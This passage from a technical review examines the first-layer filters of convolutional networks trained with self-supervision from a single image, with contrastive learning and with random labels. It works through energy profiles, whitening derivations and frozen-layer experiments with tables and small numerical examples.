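| Random filters, no training | 57.8% | 47.3% |
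| One image, no alterations | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Colour changes | 58.9% | 49.8% |
| Rotation | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| Scaling | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| Rotation and colour changes | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Scaling and colour changes | 68.1% | 62.4% |
| All three | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| Full supervision, CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 75.9% |

Without alterations, the training set was 50,000 copies of the same picture, and the network learned almost nothing useful. Scaling alone raised conv1's score by ten points, to slightly above the score with full supervision. Adding rotation and colour changes to scaling improved conv1 by only 0.2 points, but conv4 by 4.4.

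Scaling probably helps so much for two reasons. The program scales the photograph by cutting out rectangles of different sizes and stretching them, so the network receives many different parts of the picture. The same contour also appears at many sizes and degrees of sharpness, as contours do in a large collection of photographs.

However, one image is enough only because Asano and colleagues chose the alterations. They describe these as a prior, an assumption about how natural images vary. Turning or enlarging a scene usually leaves its contents recognisable, but a network can't learn this from a single picture.

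### Freezing the first two layers

A linear probe is a much weaker classifier than the rest of AlexNet, so Asano and colleagues also tested how well a deep network can use the filters. They froze the first two layers of each network trained on one photograph, then trained the remaining layers on labeled ImageNet images.

DeepCluster's layers gave an accuracy of 52.5 per cent, BiGAN's 51.4 and RotNet's 49.5. A fully supervised AlexNet reached 59.4 per cent, and an AlexNet with two frozen random layers reached 42.6. DeepCluster's improvement over the random layers was therefore about 59 per cent as large as the supervised network's.

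That leaves a gap of 6.9 points, which is not predictable from the conv1 probes alone. Much of it may come from the second layer, where DeepCluster's probe was already 4.8 points below the supervised one. Both layers were frozen together in the test, so their contributions can't be separated.

Asano and colleagues also replaced the first two layers with the scattering transform, a fixed set of Gabor-like filters. The accuracy was 49.2 per cent, close to RotNet's result. With a linear probe, the scattering transform reached only 18.9 per cent, compared with about 30 to 32 per cent for the second layers learned from one photograph. The scattering transform keeps the size of a response but erases its phase, as Shang and colleagues point out, and this loss of polarity may be part of the reason. The later layers of a deep network may be able to make up for some of the loss, but a linear probe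 can't.

### The learned filters

The 96 filters learned from one photograph closely resemble AlexNet's. Asano and colleagues found Gabor-like edge detectors and colour blobs with all three methods, but in different proportions. BiGAN's first layer has many edge detectors, whereas DeepCluster's has many filters that respond to small points and partly duplicate one another. When they trained RotNet and DeepCluster on the drawing, the edge detectors were less crisp and the probes scored lower, so some edge detectors seem necessary.

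RotNet also learns edge detectors from all of ImageNet. Gidaris and colleagues say that its first-layer filters are mostly edge detectors with many orientations and frequencies, and that they are more varied than those of a supervised AlexNet.

DeepCluster's first layer depends much more on how researchers prepare the images. When Caron and colleagues trained it on ordinary colour photographs from ImageNet, most of the first-layer filters responded only to colour. They then applied Sobel filters, which are hand-made edge filters similar to the Prewitt kernel, to the photographs, and the network learned filters that act like edge detectors. An earlier label-free method, described in *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise* (2017), also did part of the edge detection in advance by using image gradients as input, because the network might otherwise group images by colour.

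Asano and colleagues strongly changed the colours of their training images, which may have discouraged this shortcut. Colour is a less reliable way to group copies of the same patch when they differ in hue and brightness. The networks still learned colour blobs, however.

### Why crisp filters need not score higher

BiGAN's many edge detectors and DeepCluster's point-like filters gave almost the same probe accuracy at conv1, 20.4 and 20.7 per cent. One reason is that a probe measures the usable information in all the layer's outputs together, so ten identical edge detectors provide no more than one, even though they look impressive in a picture of the filters.

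Untidy filters can also combine into a clean one. Take two filters with the weights (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Added together they make (2, 0, −2), which is twice one row of Ng's light-to-dark filter. The following responses include a ReLU:

| Pixels | (2, −1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | Sum | (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
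| 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For these four steps, the sum is twice the clean filter's output, so a probe could use either. This ratio doesn't hold for every pattern. For a thin line with the pixels 0, 10, 0, the sum is 10 but the clean filter's output is 0.

Colour matters too, because large patches of blue or green help to identify a scene. Caron and colleagues' network with Sobel inputs had edge detectors but no colour, and its conv1 scored only 12.9 per cent. A network that learned to colour in greyscale photographs, and so never received colour as input, scored 12.5 per cent. Both scores are hardly better than the 11.6 per cent for random filters, which do respond to colour. Asano and colleagues list 18.0 per cent for DeepCluster's conv1 on ImageNet, probably from the version trained on colour images, whose filters mostly ignored edges. A first layer can therefore detect edges well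 and still do badly in this test.

### Contrastive learning and later methods

Many later networks use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, examined which first-layer filters result. They trained small networks with 256 filters of 11×11 pixels, followed by a ReLU or a square. The networks then averaged each filter's responses over the whole image and combined the averages into 32 outputs.

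When the two copies were crops of equal size from different positions, the filters became plain waves that filled the whole window, without fading toward the edges as a Gabor filter does. This happened with both photographs and artificial images, such as cloudy noise.

Their mathematical analysis explains the waves. Shifting an image changes the phase of each wave in it but not its strength, so an output that measures only strength is the same for both copies. Strengths at different frequencies are also nearly independent of one another from image to image, which helps to keep the outputs for different images apart. For a ReLU network and crops that wrap around the image's border, one best possible set of outputs is

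yᵢ = |X(kᵢ)| / √g(kᵢ)

apart from an overall scale. Here |X(kᵢ)| is the strength of frequency kᵢ in the image and g(kᵢ) is its average squared strength over all images. Dividing by √g whitens the chosen frequencies and leaves out the rest, so Torralba and Weiss call it partial whitening.

When Torralba and Weiss used a more typical set of alterations, with mirroring, stronger colour changes and crops of varying size and shape, the filters became much more localised, presumably because such filters keep the two copies' outputs more similar. Scaling is a plausible cause. Enlarging an image 1.5 times turns stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels into stripes with a wavelength of 6 pixels, so a filter tuned to one wavelength may respond to only one of the copies, while a sharp edge is still an edge after enlargement. This may also partly explain why scaling mattered most in Asano and colleagues'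 tests.

For most sets of alterations, the trained ReLU networks classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as simple partial whitening of the principal components, which reached 47 per cent accuracy. Only the networks with localised filters did better.

Comparisons of whole networks suggest that contrastive and supervised training produce similar early processing. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), researchers joined the lower layers of SimCLR, a contrastive network, to the upper layers of a supervised one, and vice versa. The combined networks worked well on CIFAR-10. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) reports that the intermediate layers are similar and only the last few diverge. Neither result shows that the individual first-layer filters match.

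There is less evidence for masked-image training, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. No study seems to have examined the first-layer filters of convolutional networks trained this way as closely as Torralba and Weiss examined contrastive ones. Caron and colleagues list a conv1 accuracy of 14.1 per cent, 2.5 points above random filters, for an early version of the task in which a network guessed missing pixels from their surroundings. More recent label-free models are often transformers, which don't slide small filters over the image in the same way. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), which covers the label-free models DINOv2 and iGPT, reports that their early layers also group images by simple properties such as edge density and colour warmth.

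Edge detectors don't appear in every trained network. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four learning rules. All had first-layer filters with patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. Filters from ordinary training scored 1.99 on a measure of how strongly one frequency dominates a filter, and random filters scored 1.73. This difference is small compared with the variation among filters.

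### Opposite pairs without labels

Nobody seems to have measured opposite-polarity pairs in a convolutional network trained without labels. Shang and colleagues measured pairing similarities in networks trained with labels, and Asano and colleagues describe their filters by eye without mentioning opposites.

The closest result without labels is for simulated one-dimensional images. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) reports some filters with positive peaks and others with negative peaks, and compares them to the ON and OFF cells of the retina. Both signs can therefore arise without labels, although the method's non-negative constraint may encourage them. The result does not show that the filters form near-exact pairs.

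Torralba and Weiss's networks are unlikely to contain many pairs of opposite filters, because they average each filter's responses over the whole image. For the image of the dark mug, Ng's light-to-dark filter and its negative have equal averages. For any filter and its negative, the difference between the averages after the ReLU is the filter's average response before the ReLU, which is close to zero if the filter has no bias and its weights add up to zero. An opposite filter would therefore give the later layers almost no new information.

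Asano and colleagues' networks would be a better test of the ReLU explanation. RotNet and DeepCluster use ReLUs, while BiGAN uses leaky ReLUs, which keep part of each negative response. If the explanation is right, BiGAN's filters should be less closely paired than those of the other two, even though all three networks learned from the same photograph. Their training tasks also differ, so an experiment to isolate the effect of the activation would train each method with both activations and compare the cosines.

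## Random labels: what image statistics explain and what they leave out

With random labels, unlike in self-supervised training, the correct answers don't depend on the images. A program assigns each training image a random category, so one cat may be labelled a truck and the next a ship. A large network can still learn these labels by memorising the images, but it learns nothing from them about recognising cats. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that the first layer nevertheless favours almost the same spatial frequencies as it does with true labels. They attribute this to the statistics of small image patches and to gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which reduces error in small steps.

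### The energy profile

Two networks may learn similar filters in a different order, or share the same patterns out differently among their filters. Chowers and Weiss therefore compare whole sets of filters. They measure how strongly a set responds to each principal component of the training patches, which for photographs is a wave pattern. For component i, the energy is

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

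where K is the number of filters, wₖ is the list of weights of filter k, and uᵢ is the component, with norm 1. The list of all the eᵢ is the energy profile. A 3×3 colour filter has 27 weights, so its layer has a profile of 27 numbers, running roughly from the coarsest pattern to the finest.

Suppose the patches are rows of three grey pixels. Their principal components are approximately an average (1, 1, 1)/√3, a slope (1, 0, −1)/√2 and a line (1, −2, 1)/√6. For a layer with two filters, the calculation is:

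| | Average | Slope | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared response of (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared response of (1, 1, 0) | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Mean, eᵢ² | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Profile, eᵢ | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.29 |

This layer is most sensitive to slopes and least sensitive to thin lines. Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by calculating the correlation between the layers' profiles. The correlation is 1 if the profiles have the same shape, even if one layer has larger weights.

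### How alike trained networks are

Most of their tests used VGG-11, an 11-layer version of VGG. The training images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The table gives the correlations between energy profiles.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
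| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| True labels and starting weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random labels and starting weights | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On all three collections, replacing the true labels with random ones changed the profile less than replacing VGG with ResNet did. The trained profiles peak at intermediate frequencies and are low at both ends.

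The starting weights are random and respond about equally to every component, so their profile is nearly flat. Its small bumps are due to chance, so there is no reason to expect a trained profile to match them. The correlations near zero show that the peak developed during training. They also contradict what *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* suggests, that a first layer trained on random labels stays similar to an untrained one.

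Any two smooth curves that peak in about the same place correlate strongly, so a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with clearly different sensitivity to the finest patterns.

### Why strong components come first

To explain the peak, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its single output is the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over the image. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the label.

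Because everything is linear, the output depends only on the average filter and the average patch. Every filter therefore receives the same change at each training step. This change can be split into principal components, and each component then learns separately from the others. If mᵢ is the amount of component i in the average filter, one step is, apart from constant factors,

mᵢ → mᵢ + η(bᵢ − λᵢ²mᵢ)

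Here η is the step size, λᵢ² is the average squared strength of component i in the training patches, and bᵢ measures how the component and the label vary together. Starting from zero, t steps give

mᵢ = (bᵢ/λᵢ²) · (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)

With random labels, bᵢ would be zero in an infinite collection of images. In a finite one, some accidental correlation remains, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ because a component that varies more also produces larger accidents. Replacing bᵢ with a multiple of λᵢ gives the profile

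eᵢ = c · (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

plus a small remainder from the starting weights. The constant c is the same for every component.

The next table works this out for a strong, a medium and a weak component, with η = 0.005 and c = 1.

| Training steps | Strong (λ = 10) | Medium (λ = 1) | Weak (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
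| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

After one step, the filters respond mainly to the strong component, which in photographs is a coarse pattern. The weight on this component moves half of the remaining distance to its final value at every step, so it is practically there after ten. That final value is small because a small weight is enough for an input that varies so much. The medium component needs hundreds of steps and the weak one tens of thousands, but both end up with larger weights.

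After 100 and 1,000 steps, the profile therefore peaks in the middle, as it does in real networks. When each step is small, the peak is near λ = 1.12/√(ηt), so training four times as long moves the peak to components half as strong.

Without a limit on training, eᵢ becomes proportional to 1/λᵢ. A component's strength in the layer's responses is eᵢ · λᵢ, so every component then has the same strength, which is called whitening. After 1,000 steps, the three strengths in the example are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.05, so the layer has whitened the first two components but not the third. Chowers and Weiss also prove that under complete whitening, responses at different positions are uncorrelated.

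### What the proof assumes

The derivation requires small starting weights with mean zero and a step size below 1/λᵢ² for the strongest component. It also assumes that the label is uncorrelated with each component and that patches of the same image are uncorrelated with one another.

Random labels satisfy the assumption about labels by construction. Chowers and Weiss checked true labels for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten ImageNet classes, and found correlations close to zero for every component. This is plausible, since a few neighbouring pixels contain very little information about whether an image shows a frog or a ship.

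The assumption about patches is false for photographs, because neighbouring patches share most of their pixels and even distant ones often show parts of the same sky or wall.

The proof also has a weak step. Chowers and Weiss treat the size of bᵢ as almost certain to be close to its average once the training set is large. But the spread around the average shrinks only as fast as the average itself, so it stays at about 76 per cent of the average. With one output and one set of random labels, the profile would therefore scatter around the formula instead of converging to it. The formula still holds for the typical profile over many sets of labels.

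### How well the formula fits real networks

The formula is for a linear network and might not apply to the networks in these tests, which had many layers and ReLUs and were trained with a different error measure. Chowers and Weiss kept the step size fixed and searched for the number of steps t that best matched the formula to the trained profiles. The correlation averaged 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for five ImageNet networks. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for networks that learned to separate only two CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and cats. For random starting weights it was 0.1.

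The agreement is impressive because the fit has only one adjustable number, t, for the shape of the curve. However, the best-fitting t is not the number of steps the network trained for, so the formula describes the shape of the profile but does not predict where its peak will be.

Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between values at two positions in an image, both for the raw red, green and blue pixels and for the first layer's outputs. At a distance of 10 pixels, the correlation between raw pixels is above 0.5. Random filters leave it almost unchanged because they respond equally to all components, so the coarse ones still dominate. Learned filters reduce it to about 0.2, and a perfectly whitening set would reduce it to zero. The learned layer therefore removes much of the repetition in its input, although training does not directly reward this.

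They then tested whether changing the images or the labels would change the profile. When they strengthened one component in every patch, the trained profile changed as the formula predicts. They also sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one component and used the ten resulting groups as labels. When they sorted by the 15th component, the correlation between the profile for these labels and the profile for random labels dropped to about zero. Labels can therefore reshape the first layer, but only if they are related to the strength of a pattern in small patches, and ordinary object labels hardly are.

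In this second test, the change in profile must come from the nonlinear parts of the real network. Energy is a square, so it is the same for a light-to-dark edge and its reverse. If a component is positive as often as it is negative, labels based on its energy are uncorrelated with the component itself, so the linear network could not learn them.

### An earlier proof from symmetry

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already proved a related result, which also holds for nonlinear networks, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). If the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the starting weights favour no direction, training on random labels produces first-layer weights with the same principal components as the inputs.

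The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of one component in all the inputs gives a training set as likely as the original, and the same applies to the starting weights. Training therefore cannot systematically link one component to another, whatever the architecture. The argument doesn't determine how large each component becomes. When Maennel and colleagues plotted these sizes for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the curve rose and then fell from weaker to stronger components, with both true and random labels. They could explain its shape only informally, and Chowers and Weiss later supplied the formula for the linear case.

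### What the profile cannot show

The energy profile squares every response, so replacing a filter with its negative doesn't change the profile. For the three components in the first example, a layer with the filters (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) has the profile 0, 1.41, 0, and so does a layer with two copies of (1, 0, −1). The cosine between the two filters is −1 in the layer with opposite filters and 1 in the layer with copies, so the profile contains no information about polarity or pairing.

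The profile can also stay the same when the filters' shapes change. This happens when the filters are rotated, which here means mixing them with one another in a way that preserves their total energy in every direction. For example, filters a and b can be replaced with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a is the edge filter (1, 0, −1) and b is the line filter (−1, 2, −1), the new filters are (0, 1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, −1.41, 0). Both layers have the profile 0, 1, 1.73, even though the rotation replaced an edge detector and a line detector with two narrow edge detectors.

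Whitening is ambiguous in the same way. It explains which frequencies a layer amplifies but not why its filters look like edges, because the waves, tiny spots and edge filters that Bell and Sejnowski compared all have nearly the same energy profile when suitably scaled.

In the linear network, every filter receives the same changes, so filters that start with very small weights all end up nearly identical. Such a layer can have the right profile but no variety of orientation and no opposite pairs.

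The symmetry argument by Maennel and colleagues implies that a filter and its negative are equally likely to arise, so light-to-dark and dark-to-light detectors should be equally common on average. It doesn't require each filter to have a partner in the same network, and neither study measured pairing similarity. If opposite pairs form because a ReLU discards negative responses, training on random labels should produce them too, since memorising images also requires information about them. One could check this with the trained weights from either study.

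The profile of a very small filter partly indicates its shape, because few patterns are possible. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) breaks down the 3×3 filters in all layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 into nine fixed patterns. Before training, the energy is spread evenly across these patterns. After training on ImageNet, most of it is in the plain average and the two gradients. One of these gradients has the same weights as Ng's filter, apart from scale. The preference for low frequencies therefore makes edge-like patterns common in a 3×3 grid. In an 11×11 grid, however, a wave across the whole window and a single sharp edge can both have low frequencies.

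Maennel and colleagues trained a small network with 3×3 filters on random labels, then replaced its first layer with random filters drawn to have the same variances and correlations among their weights. A new network starting from these filters learned CIFAR-10 as fast as one starting from the original learned filters, so the shapes of the individual filters made little difference in this case.

### Freezing a random first layer

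If the profile existed because it helps networks recognise objects, networks without it should do worse. Chowers and Weiss tested this by training VGG networks of several depths with a random first layer that stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10, the shallower networks did somewhat worse than fully trained ones, while the deep networks had almost the same loss and accuracy as their fully trained counterparts on both training and validation images.

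In Asano and colleagues' test of AlexNet on ImageNet, by contrast, freezing the first two layers with random weights reduced accuracy from 59.4 to 42.6 per cent. Both layers contribute to this drop. When Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) froze random layers in a version of AlexNet for *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, accuracy also dropped quickly over the first and second layers.

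A likely reason for the difference is the size and spacing of the filters:

| | VGG, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per first-layer filter | 27 | 363 |
| First-layer filters | 64 | 96 |
| Stride | 1 | 4 |
| First-layer outputs per input number | 21 | 1.9 |

VGG's 64 random filters span all 27 dimensions of a patch, so before the ReLU, a weighted sum of their responses can match the response of any 3×3 filter, including a clean edge detector. The second layer can therefore largely make up for the missing filters. AlexNet's 96 random filters span only 96 of 363 dimensions, and the closest weighted sum of them has an average cosine similarity of about 0.51 with a given edge filter.

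The ReLU adds to the difference. According to Puthawala and colleagues, large layers with random weights almost certainly lose information at 3.3 outputs per input. VGG's first layer has far more outputs per input than this, and AlexNet's has fewer. The result is for layers without convolutional structure, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) supports the explanation based on size. It trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with frozen random filters that the networks could learn to combine. The gap between these networks and ones with learned filters widened as filter size increased from 5×5 to 9×9, and closed when the networks could use more combinations. With too few combinations, the mixtures of 9×9 random filters never became as sharp as the learned filters.

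The amount of data may also matter. Yosinski and colleagues were responding to an earlier study in which random filters did almost as well as learned ones on the small Caltech-101 dataset. They suggest that the fully trained networks in that study overfitted, which made the random filters look better by comparison. They also warn that their own results may understate how well random filters perform, because they did not tune their settings for random weights. With three random layers, training failed and accuracy was no better than guessing.

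The frozen-layer test therefore shows that deep VGGs don't need a learned first layer on CIFAR-10, but AlexNet benefits from one on ImageNet. Random labels give stronger evidence that usefulness isn't the cause of the profile, because the same peak develops even when there are no objects to recognise.

### Shared patterns beyond the first layer

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) calculated the principal components of the small grids of weights that each layer of a VGG-11 applies to its incoming maps. From the second layer onwards, the main components were nearly the same in every layer. They were also similar across grid sizes of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7, and across networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training on ImageNet with random labels produced slightly distorted versions of the same components.

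The first layer behaved differently, and Guth and Ménard show its components separately but don't explain the difference in detail. One possible reason is that the first layer receives raw pixels, which have strong coarse patterns and closely related colours, whereas later layers receive the rectified outputs of other filters. Guth and Ménard's result extends the finding about random labels to the later layers, but the common set of patterns does not describe conv1.

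Guth and Ménard built a simplified VGG with ten fixed spatial filters, the five leading patterns and their negatives, followed by a ReLU. Like CReLU, this network has opposite pairs by design. Training changed only how the maps were combined, and the network kept most of the original accuracy.

How the layers combined maps did depend on the labels. Guth and Ménard compared these weights on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected for unrelated directions and 1 is about the highest value expected from two networks of this size. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 when compared with networks trained on random labels. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were much more alike up to the fifth layer. Training on random labels can therefore produce familiar spatial patterns even when the network combines them quite differently from one trained on true labels.

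### When the training signal changes the filters

The formula contains no term for the content of the labels. For a given collection of images, the profile depends only on the step size and the number of steps. Kihara and colleagues' event-camera study is a useful counterexample, because their ResNet-34 networks all trained on ImageNet photographs but learned from different targets. One learned from the true labels, another only from the outputs of a network trained on event-camera data, and a third from both, with a weight of 80 per cent on the true labels.

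The researchers measured two properties of the 64 first-layer filters. The first is the correlation between a filter's weights for different colours, which is high when the filter responds mainly to brightness. The second is the correlation between neighbouring weights, which is high when the filter is smooth.

| Training target | Between colours | Between neighbouring weights |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.549 | 0.391 |
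| True labels and event network | 0.544 | 0.398 |
| Event network only | 0.747 | 0.575 |

The network trained only on the event network's outputs had much smoother and less colourful filters. Smoother weights have less energy in fine patterns, so its energy profile has probably shifted towards low frequencies, although Kihara and colleagues didn't calculate it. Adding the event network's outputs to the true labels barely changed the filters' smoothness or colourfulness.

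Kihara and colleagues connect the smooth filters to the statistics of event data. An event camera doesn't record evenly lit surfaces, so coarse patterns are less dominant in its images. When frequency increases tenfold, the power in ordinary photographs falls to about 1/290 of its original value, but in the event images it falls only to about 1/30. The ResNet-34 never received these images, so any influence must have reached it through the other network's outputs.

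The comparison is confounded by differences in how the training photographs were altered. The network with smooth filters trained only on resized, centre-cropped photographs, while the other two also trained on strongly altered versions, with random crops, colour changes and erased rectangles. Kihara and colleagues argue that weaker alterations alone are unlikely to produce smooth, oriented filters. But Torralba and Weiss found that, at least in contrastive learning, changing the alterations can produce localised filters instead of waves, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that the alterations explain the difference.

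The formula suggests another explanation, which nobody seems to have tested. Fine patterns grow last, so a target that drives learning more weakly could leave the first layer at an earlier, smoother stage. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training a ResNet-34 on the outputs of an ordinary image classifier, with the same mild alterations, and recording its energy profile throughout training.

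The individual filters differ less than the averages suggest. Kihara and colleagues matched each filter in one network with the most similar filter in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of the matches. In the first layer, this average was between 0.53 and 0.58 for every pair of networks they compared, so the networks trained with event data were not clearly closer to each other than to the ordinary one. The event-trained networks distinctly resembled each other only in the next group of layers. The measure keeps the sign of the cosine, so it counts a filter as poorly matched if its only counterpart in the other network has the opposite polarity.
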